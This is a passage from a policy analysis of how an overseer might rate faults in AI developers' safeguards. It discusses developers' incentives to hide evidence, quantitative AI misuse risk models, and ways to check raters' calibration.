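Their objection about research is especially strong for AI. Suppose a log review costs a developer 1 unit and a lower rating would save it 10. The review is worth paying for only if it has more than a 10% chance of lowering the rating. Specialists don't yet agree on how to model AI risk, so a developer that needed general agreement to get a lower rating might put that chance near zero.

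An overseer can keep the high default rating and still reward evidence by publishing in advance the specific tests that would lower it. For instance, it could promise to lower the filter gap to White if a log review catches 90% of planted attempts and finds no real ones. The developer would then know how the review could change the rating, and nobody would have to settle the wider scientific dispute first.

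### Incentives to hide evidence

A developer that can lower its rating with good evidence also has a reason to withhold bad evidence. If it runs several noisy tests of its safeguards and submits only the most favourable result, they will usually look better than they are. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that developers would publicise successes and leave out failures. They also noted the lack of standard templates for reporting test results. An overseer could require developers to register each test before running it and to submit every result.

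A high default rating can also discourage developers from reporting a fault. Suppose a hidden fault has a 10% chance of coming to light, and the developer would lose 50 units if it did. The average loss from hiding it is then 5 units. The developer does better to report the fault if that leads to a best-estimate rating and a loss of 2 units, but does better to hide it if reporting leads to a high rating and a loss of 10.

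The overseer could make hiding faults unprofitable by raising the penalty above 100 units or by finding more of them. It could also reduce fines or extend deadlines for developers that report their own faults. It should not lower the rating, because the risk is the same whoever reports the fault.

Some developers may avoid collecting evidence. If a finding without logs gets an average rating, a developer that suspects misuse is better off without them. A high default rating removes this advantage, which is the best argument for using one when the developer controls the evidence. But the penalty for missing logs must be at least as severe as the rating that incriminating logs would bring. Otherwise a developer with something to hide would still prefer to have no logs, so the overseer also needs a rule that logs must be kept.

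### What quantitative AI risk models could supply

All these procedures need numbers that someone can defend. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to produce them in six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step and the resulting harm.
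3. Estimate these values for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how a given score would change each value.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

The experts give a most likely value and a range for each factor, so the simulation produces both a mean and a 95th percentile. An auditor could rate a fault by running such a simulation once with the safeguard working and once with it off, then taking the difference between the results.

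*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. The paper recommends against using the exact figures for decisions yet, and one of its results illustrates why. The researchers used language models in place of experts for most estimates, and in two scenarios the mean risk appeared to fall when attackers had AI. This was partly because the language models sometimes gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed the high values that had raised the mean. So an overconfident estimator can lower a risk estimate without evidence that the risk is lower.

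Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common risk thresholds for several developers and got much further with cyberattacks than with biology. They started from an estimate that cyberattacks cause about $500 billion in damage worldwide each year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They multiplied the added harm from AI by a factor for how freely people can use the model. An auditor could represent a filter gap as a temporary rise in that factor. But the factors are the researchers' guesses, and replacing them would require audits of how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards.

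For biology, they could not set a usable threshold because there are too few past attacks to check a model against. They did describe a possible one, under which stronger safeguards would be due when the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in an attacker's chance of success passed a preset level, such as a doubling. The increase would have to come from the hardest steps, such as obtaining, preparing and spreading the agent. Nobody has yet published suitable expert estimates for those steps. Such estimates would help an auditor estimate the filter gap's third input, the chance of severe harm after a useful answer, though logs would still be better evidence of how many people tried.

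Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of the annual damage but show that the same repairs would reduce it most. An overseer could then prioritize those repairs, even if the two estimates put the same finding in different bands.

### Checking the raters

To find out how good its raters are, an overseer needs them to record the bound, the best estimate and the inputs for each finding before new evidence arrives. The overall risk can almost never be observed, but the overseer can later check some of the inputs against logs and tests. Recording the inputs as numbers makes this check possible. As Murray and colleagues point out, a prediction that damage will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than a prediction that it will rise "significantly".

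If a rater's bounds really are 95th percentiles, about 5% of the true values should exceed them. If someone later measures 40 independent inputs, about two should be above their bounds. If eight are, the bounds are almost certainly too low, because with accurate bounds the chance of eight or more is less than 0.1%. If none are, the bounds may be too high, but this would happen about 13% of the time even with accurate bounds. With 100 inputs, that chance falls to 0.6%.

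An auditor can check best estimates by comparing their total with the actual number of attempts. In the filter case, the auditor expected an average of 0.27 attempts per gap, so 50 similar gaps should produce about 13. If the logs contain 40, the estimates were probably too low.

The overseer should also publish how often ratings move up or down, and by how much. The number of moves alone can be misleading. Suppose ten findings each have a mean risk of 10 in a million, which is White. Later evidence shows that nine added 1 in a million and one added 91 in a million. The average was exactly right, but nine ratings drop to Green and only one rises to Yellow, which looks like habitual over-rating. Ratings set at a bound should come down even more often. A rater who uses the mean is biased only if the rises and falls don't balance in size over many findings.

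These checks should include a random sample of the findings the overseer closed at screening. The overseer could also give the same file to two raters who work separately. The NRC considers its procedure objective if different people reach the same result from the same inputs and assumptions. But two raters can agree and both be wrong, as happened at Davis-Besse.
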